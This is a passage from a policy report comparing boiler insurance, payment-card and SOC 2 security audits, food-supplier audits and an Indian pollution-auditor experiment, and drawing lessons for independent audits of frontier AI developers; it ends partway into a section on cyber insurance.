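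A lower accident rate among insured premises would not prove that inspection caused it, because the factory mutuals accepted only well-protected mills, which would have had fewer fires anyway. A fair test would compare similar mills with and without inspection, or follow the same mills before and after they joined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a study of US car insurance that separated the two effects. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring by their insurer, but those who accepted it also became 30% safer. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such precedents, but the study shows how an AI insurer could check whether its audits change behaviour.

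Engineering and law also made boilers safer without any help from insurers. Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured and exploded often, but Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions soon after the federal government began regulating their design, construction and inspection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of American steamboats, found that an 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, whereas an 1838 law did not. But steamboats had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research on boilers may have done more good than regulation. Stronger metal, the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and state inspection laws would have protected insured and uninsured premises alike, so a fall in explosions after such changes cannot be credited to insurers alone.

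Private inspection may also have delayed laws on boiler inspection. Fairbairn wanted his association to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", and in 1869 the private inspection bodies opposed a bill to make inspection compulsory. The sponsors withdrew it, probably under pressure from these bodies, according to Bartrip. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection in 1871.

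### How AI compares

Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to study the causes. In the 1850s, the United States had a boiler explosion almost every four days, according to HSB. Some AI failures may also be frequent enough to study, such as customer-service chatbots promising refunds their owners do not offer. An insurer could count these mistakes and compare companies that use different safeguards, but it has no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout therefore expects insurers of extreme AI risks to model what could cause a disaster instead of relying on past claims.

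Trout argues that rare but enormous losses can make insurers work harder, because they cannot wait for claims data. He cites nuclear insurers, who inspect power plants and adjust premiums to the plants' engineering. This weakens the argument that insurance needs frequent losses. But nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat or pressure a component will withstand. AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to calculate when an AI system will pursue a harmful goal, so an insurer's model of an AI catastrophe would depend much more on guesswork. Trout himself concludes that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has identified.

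The causes of an AI failure are also harder to find. After a boiler explosion, an engineer could look for the place where the iron first tore. An AI developer may have a complete log of what an agent did and still not know why the agent did it. Some causes are easier to establish, such as an agent having access to files it did not need, and an insurer could require customers to correct them.

An AI system can pass a test and then fail when given the same instruction again. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. More attempts help, but only until the developer changes the model. Tests of fixed controls, such as whether an agent can make a payment without a person's approval, are more like a boiler inspection, as long as the company does not change the controls afterwards.

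A criminal looking for a way round an AI model's safeguards can adapt to the inspector's methods, whereas corrosion in a boiler cannot. Trout expects insurers to have more difficulty reducing losses from deliberate misuse. Cyber insurers, who face such attackers, have weaker claims data than the old boiler companies had. AI insurers could share reports of attacks, but old reports would become less useful as attackers changed tactics.

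Insurers can at least pay for AI failures, as they did for burst boilers, but how hard they try to prevent failures depends on the size and wording of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Hartford's early policies covered only the boiler, machinery and buildings. By Fitch's time, policies also covered deaths and injuries, and new liability and compensation laws had made large claims for these more likely. How much an AI insurer stands to lose when outsiders are harmed likewise depends on liability law.

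But liability insurers can also reduce claims by helping policyholders avoid blame, for example by hiding damaging records. Trout therefore prefers clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal tactics. For catastrophic risks, he recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by a few major AI developers, and expects that governments would have to make such cover compulsory. A mutual with so few members would face Allen's problem of paying for one very large loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. He notes that American nuclear operators formed a mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident. Allen found partners before his own mill had burned, but mill fires were common in his time.

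## Payment cards and business software: security audits required by contract

A shop that takes card payments has to meet the card industry's security standard, and a software company that wants large customers usually has to show them an accountants' report called SOC 2. Both requirements spread through private contracts, with little help from the law. Under both, the company being audited usually hires the auditor, and the auditor seldom pays if hackers later break in, whereas the boiler insurer Hartford inspected boilers at its own expense and paid when one burst.

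### From the card network to the shop

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has twelve main requirements. For example, a company must encrypt card numbers it sends over the internet, limit which staff can see them, and test its security regularly. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB created and run the council that sets the standard, but each network enforces it separately, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014).

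Visa and Mastercard usually have no direct contract with a merchant. They deal with the acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. In *Compliance Validation*, Visa holds acquirers responsible for ensuring that all their merchants comply. The acquirer therefore writes the standard into each merchant's contract as a flow-down clause. If the card network fines the acquirer, the acquirer can recover the money from the merchant. Unlike the small software vendor in the earlier hospital example, an acquirer has the bargaining power to enforce the clause, because a merchant cannot take cards without an acquirer.

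Nick Economidis, an underwriter at the insurer Beazley, warned that merchants often sign these contracts without understanding them, and that a breach can cost them far more than the fines (LexisNexis, *Payment card industry regulations unknown and misunderstood risks of non compliance abound*, 2013).

All merchants must comply, but larger ones must provide stronger proof. According to BSI, a standards and certification company, Visa's Level 1 covers merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year, Level 2 those with 1 to 6 million, Level 3 those with 20,000 to 1 million, and Level 4 the smallest. Levels 3 and 4 depend mainly on online sales, so a shop that sells little online can stay in Level 4 with up to 1 million transactions a year, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2014).

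A Level 1 merchant must file a yearly Report on Compliance. A Qualified Security Assessor accredited by the council usually writes it, but Visa also accepts a report by the merchant's own staff if a company officer signs it. Smaller merchants generally attest to their own compliance in a questionnaire and pay an approved company to scan their systems for weaknesses every three months.

This arrangement concentrates the expensive audits where most of the card data is. American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data* reported that Level 1 merchants handled about half of Visa's transactions at the time. UBC Finance, a Canadian university's finance office, tells its departments that an acquirer can move a small merchant up to Level 1 after a breach. Companies that process payments for others face a lower threshold, since a thief who breaks into one processor can reach the customers of many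 shops. Visa requires these companies to have a yearly on-site assessment by an outside assessor once they handle more than 300,000 transactions.

### Compliance between audits

A yearly audit gives a company a reason to put its security in order once a year. Verizon, which employs PCI assessors, measured compliance between audits by checking companies some months before their next yearly assessment. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment. The table shows nine years of results from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

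| Year | Companies with every required control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The average company was missing fewer security controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though the share of fully compliant companies collapsed after 2016. Both can be true because a company that lacks one control out of 250 counts as non-compliant, just like one that lacks 50.

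A small sample may also partly explain the sharp fall in 2023. Verizon's scores for the twelve requirements that year are all whole multiples of 1/63, which suggests that it examined about 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant. For 2019 it had 334 reports, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. Verizon warns that it had less data for 2021 and 2022, and suspects that work on a new version of the standard distracted companies in 2023.

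The figures are therefore poor evidence of a decline, but they show that lapses are common. Even in the best year, almost 45% of companies failed to meet some part of the standard. Some of the gaps would help an attacker. In 2023, about a quarter of companies fell short on protecting their systems against known software flaws, and more than half fell short on regular security testing. Verizon sells advice on staying compliant, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such problems, and its clients are not a random sample. Its explanation is still plausible. It says many companies took a "fire and forget" approach because the standard did not explicitly require them to test how well a control worked after installing it.

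### Heartland and Target

In April 2008, the security company Trustwave assessed Heartland Payment Systems, a large American card processor, as compliant with PCI DSS. From about June, thieves stole nearly 130 million records from Heartland. Trustwave passed another processor, RBS WorldPay, in July. About three months later, a gang took more than $9.4 million from cash machines in 12 hours. In September 2013, Trustwave passed the retailer Target, weeks before malware on Target's network began collecting customers' data.

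The Star Tribune counted at least six companies besides Target that had suffered breaches after a clean review from Trustwave. But Trustwave had carried out thousands of assessments, most with no known problem afterwards, so a handful of breaches does not show that its work was worse than its competitors'. Outsiders could not compare assessors, because Visa and Mastercard kept secret which assessor had checked which merchant.

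Visa blamed the breached companies. In March 2009 it removed Heartland from its public list of compliant processors and said that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. The blogger Dissent (2009) quoted the claim in *Pointer* and asked in the headline whether it was "a little revisionist history". By Visa's account, Heartland could have been compliant in April and lapsed by the time of the theft.

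Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, blamed the assessor, telling the Star Tribune that Trustwave's report was full of "glaring errors" and had missed one of Heartland's data centres. Trustwave declined to comment. Carr also doubted that a perfect assessment would have prevented the theft, which suggests a weakness in the standard as well. He had reason to shift the blame, and Visa, which helped to create the standard, had reason to defend it.

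Visa's assertion doesn't show that compliance protects companies. In Verizon's 2019 data, 72% of companies were missing at least one control on an ordinary day. If that was typical, investigators would find most breached companies non-compliant even if the missing controls had nothing to do with the breaches. Investigators also know where the thieves got in, and can keep looking until they find a fault. Visa would need to compare the breach rates of compliant and non-compliant companies.

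A different experiment could separate bad audits from later lapses by having a second assessor re-examine a random sample of companies within a week of their passing. The companies would have had little time to lapse, so most of the faults found would be ones the first assessor had missed or judged differently. Vijayan (2015) reports that one assessor may certify a company that another would fail, and that a company can fall out of compliance just by adding a server. The second assessor would therefore still have to check for recent changes.

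Assessors had reasons to hurry. A former Trustwave assessor told the Star Tribune that he did about one assessment a week, and that an employee on $100,000 a year could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by completing as many as possible. At 50 assessments a year, that is $600 to $1,000 per report. People in the industry said that Trustwave sold cheap audits to win customers for more profitable services. A lawyer told the newspaper that most assessors' contracts also limit what they owe if something goes wrong. An assessor could therefore lose a customer by being strict but had little to fear from being lax. Researchers have studied this problem in experiments on auditor pay.

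### What the breach cost Heartland

Heartland put the cost of the breach at $139.4 million, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. That included nearly $60 million for a settlement with Visa and more than $26 million in legal fees. Heartland had recovered about $30 million from insurers. In 2010, it agreed to pay Mastercard up to $41.1 million.

Visa was more lenient about Heartland's access to its network. It let Heartland, the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, keep operating under strict conditions, with two years of probation after recertification, according to Electronic Payments International. SC Media's *Heartland again PCI compliant* reports that Visa also assured merchants it would not fine them for using Heartland. Visa restored Heartland to the list on May 4, 2009, less than two months after removing it, according to Fox Rothschild's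 *Heartland reestablishes PCI compliance* (2009).

Expelling Heartland would have disrupted payments at the many shops that relied on it, and Visa earns money from those payments. Even a card network, which has far more leverage than most customers, could not easily cut off a supplier of that size. Large fines and settlements were a more credible threat, because they hurt Heartland without stopping the shops' sales.

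Evidence that PCI DSS reduced breaches is weaker. American Banker reported that all of the roughly 1,252 largest US merchants had confirmed to Visa that their sales systems did not store prohibited card data. If accurate, that is an improvement, since thieves cannot steal data that a shop has not kept, but it does not show whether breach rates fell after the standard was introduced. The benefit is also limited to card data. The hosting company Hosting.com passed its PCI assessment in June 2012, and in October hackers broke into one of its servers and exposed information on more than 15,000 people that it held for medical groups.

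### SOC 2

Business software has no equivalent of Visa. For a SOC 2 report, a software vendor hires an accounting firm to examine its security controls and give an opinion on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2, but it cannot make a vendor commission a report. Customers do that by asking for one before they sign a contract. Having a report can decide whether a vendor wins a large contract, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*.

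There are two types of report. Suppose a vendor has a rule that employees who leave must lose access to customer data within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule is suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the rule worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The auditor might pick 25 people who left in that time and look up when each lost access. If three of them could still log in a week later, the report should list these as exceptions. If nobody left, the auditor cannot test the rule in practice and should say so.

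A Type II report is much better evidence, but even a clean one leaves a lot to the vendor's discretion. PCI DSS prescribes many controls in detail, while the SOC 2 criteria are more general and the vendor chooses its own controls to meet them, so another vendor might allow 30 days instead of 24 hours. The vendor also decides which systems the audit covers, so a customer could receive a clean report that leaves out the product it is buying. Every report addresses security, but availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.

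The SOC 2 criteria are too narrow for a customer worried about AI safety. An AI company can keep its customers' data secure and still sell a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, and an ordinary SOC 2 audit would not test for that. A company could also earn an AI management-system certificate without such a test.

### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused it of faking compliance on a large scale. DeepDelver (2026) analysed a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and found the same distinctive sentence in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had described its own company. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing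 independent work.

Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it does not issue audit reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its templates are only starting points. It also says that similar wording is to be expected because many clients adopt the same controls.

That reply could explain why the lists of controls match, but it is a less convincing explanation of the test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports state that the audited company lost no clients during the period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted former clients' data. Even if 95% of such companies lose no client in three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 600,000 (0.95^259), assuming the companies are independent of one another. All 259 reports also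 state that key staff had not changed significantly.

This is strong evidence that someone copied the conclusions, at least into the drafts, but it does not prove that the auditors skipped their tests. DeepDelver compared the drafts with some of the final reports and found no changes except the signature, which makes independent testing less likely. Only the auditors' working papers or testimony could establish whether they ran the tests.

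In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later attacked DeepDelver's motives, alleging that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Even if true, this has little bearing on whether the reports are authentic, and Kaushik refers to the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own. He also conceded that Delve had grown too quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms, offered clients free repeat audits and halted automation that affected the audit process. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), though one of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways".

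DeepDelver's account also shows why a client might accept a weak audit. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, with a second certification and a security test included. The company then adopted written security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it did not have time to correct them. It wanted a report that would satisfy its customers, and had little reason to pay for a stricter audit if those customers would not notice the difference.

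*The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, says that such practices are probably not the norm elsewhere but that there is no way to tell.

### Concentrated and scattered buyers

A card network sets one standard for millions of merchants. It learns of breaches across the whole system, knows who assessed the companies involved, and can demand money through the acquirer. A software buyer sees one vendor's report and seldom has anything to compare it with. The repetition in the Delve reports became obvious only when someone compared hundreds of them.

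However, a customer could have noticed some of the alleged faults by reading a single report. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports list insurance against cyberattacks as a control, then state that the auditor could not test it because no attack had occurred. An auditor can confirm that a company has insurance by asking for the policy, so a customer who read that statement should have been suspicious. But Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it.

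For each buyer, this may be a reasonable way to save time. One expert could check a report for all of a vendor's customers, but each customer would rather have someone else pay, as with a shared audit of an AI developer. A vendor that can win the same contracts with a $6,000 report has little reason to pay $40,000 for a more thorough one, so adverse selection favours careless auditors.

In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, argues that oversight has not kept pace with demand for quick, cheap reports, and he wants the AICPA to police the use of its logo. The AICPA could run checks that no buyer will run alone, such as comparing reports from the same audit firm to look for identical results. But it does not lose money when a vendor is hacked, and its members earn fees from the audits, so it has weaker reasons to be strict than an insurer like Hartford had.

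Companies that buy frontier AI resemble software buyers more than card networks. There are many of them, they have different needs, and few could tell a thorough safety audit from a superficial one. If they each start asking for audits on their own, developers will have an incentive to find the quickest auditor whose report their customers accept. Naming a level such as AAL-2 in the contract would help only if someone checked that the auditor had done the work that level requires.

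Weak audits are easier to prevent for frontier AI than for SOC 2 because there are so few developers. Thousands of software vendors have their own SOC 2 reports, most of which only their customers see. The handful of frontier AI developers would need perhaps one main report each. If they published the auditor's name, scope, dates and tests, outside experts could examine every report, and a weak one would be hard to hide. Buyers could also insist on unannounced checks between audits to catch lapses like those Verizon found.

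## Food retailers: supplier audits and the problem of who pays the auditor

Large grocery chains require safety audits of the factories and farms that supply them. As with SOC 2 audits, the supplier usually hires the auditor. Two American suppliers, the Peanut Corporation of America and Jensen Farms, sold food that killed people after auditors had rated their plants "superior". An experiment with polluting factories in India tested whether auditors report more honestly when someone else chooses and pays them.

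### Walmart's demand for certification

Retailers and manufacturers formed the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in May 2000, partly because suppliers faced more and more audits and the industry could not agree on a standard, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI)*. The GFSI compares private food-safety standards with its own requirements and recognises those that meet them. A supplier can then show several retailers the same certificate.

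The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) seemed to languish until Walmart adopted it, according to Food Engineering's *GFSI Update* (2012). In February 2008, Walmart became the first nationwide US grocery chain to require certification to a GFSI-recognised standard. The rule covered factories that made Walmart's own brands and other suppliers of foods such as produce, meat and fish, according to Walmart's *Wal-Mart Becomes First Nationwide U.S. Grocer To Adopt Global Food Safety Initiative* (2008). Suppliers had to complete initial certification between July and December 2008 and full certification by July 2009. Walmart served more than 176 million customers a week, so few suppliers could realistically refuse. Walmart extended the requirement to all its markets by 2010, according to GFSI (2020).

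The rule covered factories that sold to Walmart, but it reached their ingredient suppliers only if the factories demanded something similar from them. In 2009, for example, Kellogg was on a list of companies certified to SQF, one of the recognised standards. Yet it had bought peanut products from a plant with a much less demanding audit, as Supermarket News reported.

Other retailers relied less on certificates. Costco chose its own auditing companies and sent its own inspectors. Walmart later said in IFT's *Food Safety at Walmart* that certification was an integral part of how it checked suppliers, but that its checks went beyond it.

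The spread of Walmart's rule is much easier to measure than its effect on food safety. Walmart reports that sales of its own brands have grown since 2008, but sales don't measure contamination. The number of recalls would also be hard to interpret, because factories find more problems when they test more often. A better measure would be the share of products that test positive for Salmonella or Listeria before and after certification. Because suppliers had different deadlines in 2008, researchers could have compared newly certified factories with those still waiting.

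### Peanut Corporation of America

The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanut products to food manufacturers from plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. By March 2009, investigators had linked Salmonella in its products to at least 691 illnesses and nine deaths. Kellogg alone recalled more than 7 million cases of food, at a cost of $65 million to $70 million.

Kellogg had relied partly on audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008 by AIB International, which rated the plant "superior". PCA paid for these audits to meet its customers' requirements, according to press reports quoted by Perishable Pundit. Stupak, the congressman who led the hearings, said in his opening statement that PCA also selected AIB (*Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*, 2009).

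AIB did a standard check of manufacturing practices, which cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. Kellogg's recall cost at least 65,000 times as much. AIB told Supermarket News that its auditor examined documents, equipment and buildings at a single point in time. He checked that PCA had a programme to look for contamination, but did not ask for the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that the plant had received several positive Salmonella test results in 2008.

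Asking for the results might not have been enough. Another company, NSF Cook & Thurber, asked for them when it inspected the Georgia plant in April 2008, but PCA did not show it any positive ones. The FDA obtained them only by invoking a federal law against bioterrorism. A better-paid or more independent auditor would have been more likely to ask, but would still have needed a way to find out what PCA was hiding.

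Stupak blamed the conflict of interest. He contrasted AIB's ratings with audits by Nestlé's own staff, who found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan to control hazards such as Salmonella at the Georgia plant in 2002. After finding similar problems in Texas in 2006, Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier. Nestlé would have had to recall its own products if PCA's peanuts were contaminated, so its auditors had good reason to inspect the plants thoroughly.

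The comparison is suggestive, but Nestlé's auditors visited in different years and may have had more time and a wider brief than AIB's. NSF Cook & Thurber's audit also suggests that payment doesn't explain everything. The firm reported to a client it declined to name, which the New York Times identified as the insurer AIG. AIG would neither confirm nor deny this. The auditor found 21 failures to comply but still scored the plant 91, which put it in the bottom quarter of the plants the firm audited that year. A client who saw only the score could easily have thought the plant was doing well.

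Stupak also quoted a December 2008 email from AIB's auditor to the plant manager: "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor." He said the audit that followed ended in a "superior" rating. AIB's chief executive replied that the email was sent to arrange an audit for March 2009, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). The email is therefore poor evidence about the earlier ratings, although it suggests a friendly relationship.

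PCA's customers could have done more with the information they had. An earlier outside audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, the steps at which a factory controls a hazard, such as roasting nuts long enough to kill bacteria. At a hearing, one congressman told the companies that this meant PCA had no plan to kill Salmonella, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). But the co-owner of Vitamin Cottage, a grocery chain, told the same hearing that small businesses lacked the resources to audit their suppliers.

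The SQF Institute, which runs the SQF standard, told Supermarket News that PCA's audits were not comparable with its own. An SQF auditor would have asked for proof of the test results, along with up to a year of records on cleaning, pest control and training. SQF also barred auditors from consulting for the companies they audited. But it let suppliers pay their auditors, announced visits in advance and did not require auditors to take samples. An SQF audit would have corrected AIB's failure to ask for the results, but PCA could still have hidden bad results from the auditor.

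### Jensen Farms

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a Listeria outbreak. The final count was 147 illnesses and 33 deaths, according to CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the demand for an audit reached the farm. A large retailer gave the farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, a list of about ten acceptable auditors. Frontera passed the list to the farm, which chose Primus Labs. Primus subcontracted the work to a smaller company, Bio Food Safety. The retailer had enough leverage to insist on an audit, but it let the farm choose the auditor from its list.

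In August 2010, Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the farm's packing plant a score of 95%. He had previously worked for the farm as a consultant. The owners said that when they asked him how they could improve, he told them their cooling machine was a possible source of contamination because it reused its water. They replaced it with second-hand equipment built for potatoes and stopped adding chlorine or any other disinfectant to the wash water. Walzel told the committee that he could not remember whether he had given any advice.

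In July 2011, another auditor from Bio Food Safety spent about four hours at the plant and gave it 96%. He marked the wooden surfaces on the packing tables, the lack of hot water for hand washing and the open doors as major deficiencies. He also wrote on the front page that the wash water contained no disinfectant, but deducted no points for it. The FDA later named the untreated water and the new equipment as two probable causes of the contamination.

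The auditor made no deduction because Primus's rules took off points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance, and the FDA had issued only guidance on washing melons. Even an honest auditor who followed these rules would have given the same score, because the audit left out the main danger.

This makes Jensen Farms weaker evidence against supplier-paid audits than it first appears, though payment may still have influenced the rules. Primus had more than 3,000 clients, so losing any one of them would have mattered little, but many might have chosen another auditor from the retailer's list if Primus had become known for strictness. Its president told the committee that Primus measured suppliers against the industry's baseline and would be "a rogue element" if it held them to higher standards. Primus passed 98.7% of the facilities it audited in 2010, so a pass gave buyers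 little help in choosing between suppliers. The pass rate alone does not prove leniency, since most facilities may have been clean.

Frontera's executives could not recall a buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix anything. The farm therefore had no commercial reason to correct the deficiencies the auditor had listed.

Laboratory tests might have exposed the problem. On an unannounced visit in September 2011, the FDA took 39 samples around the plant, and 13 contained Listeria. If a third of all possible samples would have tested positive on the day of the audit, an auditor who took two at random would have had a 44% chance of missing the contamination, and one who took ten would have had about a 2% chance. This supports the SQF Institute's objection that one or two samples are unreliable, but it shows that a modest number could have been enough. After the outbreak, many major retailers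 began testing melons themselves, and Primus expected buyers to require auditors to take samples in the plants.

### The experiment in Gujarat

To measure how much difference it makes when the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, researchers need to compare similar companies under different rules. Neither outbreak offers that comparison. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports one from 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

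The state required these plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and letting the regulator withdraw an auditor's certification for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

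Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
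- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

For the bonus, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. They averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, then combined them:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

A Δ of zero means the auditor's readings matched the engineers' on average, and a negative Δ means the auditor reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees.

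Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same plants, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations under the new one. This is strong evidence that the terms of employment changed how auditors behaved, and that the new system didn't simply attract more honest ones.

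Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

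The share of pollution readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it ordered or threatened these penalties in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of penalties. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the plants would have had little reason to change.

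### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, if fees rose without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and do no more work. Repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again.

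When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old one. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if engineers had recently repeated their readings there, perhaps because the auditors realised that someone could check their work anywhere.

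The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain assumptions about the harm that pollution causes.

### Remedies for a private buyer or insurer

A buyer could copy random assignment fairly easily if it already had a list of acceptable auditors. The retailer that let Jensen Farms choose from ten auditors could have picked one by lot instead. A large AI customer could do the same if its contract required the developer to cooperate with the auditor drawn. But if 50 customers each drew their own auditor, the developer would face 50 audits, the kind of duplication that helped lead to the GFSI. To avoid this, the customers would need to agree on a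 single draw.

Few auditors have the skills to examine a frontier developer, so the list may be very short, and some of those on it may have business ties to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. A new auditor would need a long time to understand a frontier developer, so it would make sense to assign one for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits, which have the same problem. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation alone is not enough if the audited company picks the next auditor.

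A central fund is harder to organise, since each buyer may wait for the others to pay, but each share could be small. If 500 customers split the cost of a $1 million audit and $200,000 of repeat checks, each would pay $2,400. An insurer could collect the money through its premiums, as Hartford did for boiler inspections. Developers could also contribute, as long as they could not withhold the money after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the developer pay only at the two highest assurance levels, but the Gujarat results suggest that the conflict of interest can corrupt even simple measurements.

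A fixed fee removes the incentive to win work by cutting corners, but the buyer must set it high enough to cover a proper audit. In Gujarat, the market price was about 40% below that cost. Anyone setting a fee for AI audits would have to estimate the cost with much less experience, and raise the fee when models became harder to test.

Repeat checks are the easiest remedy for a single buyer or insurer to adopt, because it can hire a second auditor without reorganising the market. But rechecking one audit in five works less well when each auditor does few audits. In Gujarat, an audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If a team falsified all 15 audits and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the team would avoid any recheck only about 3.5% of the time. An auditor that falsified audits of two AI developers would avoid any recheck 64% of the time.

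It would be better for a second auditor to repeat part of every AI audit. If the first auditor reported 100 test results and had invented ten of them, repeating 20 tests at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. The second auditor would need the same model version and settings. Repeat checks work best on measurements. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safety culture is good enough, so a bonus for agreement might encourage them to copy each other's opinions.

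An insurer that pays claims has good reason to want an honest audit, unless it keeps little of the risk or also earns money from the standard or the audit. These exceptions may apply to the AI Underwriting Company. The insurer also has to act on what it learns. In Gujarat, harsh penalties for the worst offenders mainly led those offenders to improve. An insurer could reach more companies by raising the premium a little for each serious finding and refusing cover only to the most dangerous companies.

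## Cyber insurance: security controls as a condition of cover

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacked or failed computer systems, such as ransoms, lost sales and claims from people whose data has leaked. A cyber insurer loses money when a policyholder's defences fail, so it has a better reason to check them than an auditor paid by the policyholder. For years insurers asked applicants few questions about their security. Losses from ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, rose sharply around 2020. Insurers then began to refuse applicants that lacked basic security controls, but they often still accepted an applicant's statement that it had the controls without checking.

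### Ransomware and the new requirements

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the history of cyber insurance into phases of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. Insurers once used a brief yearly questionnaire to decide whether to cover a company, according to National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate*.

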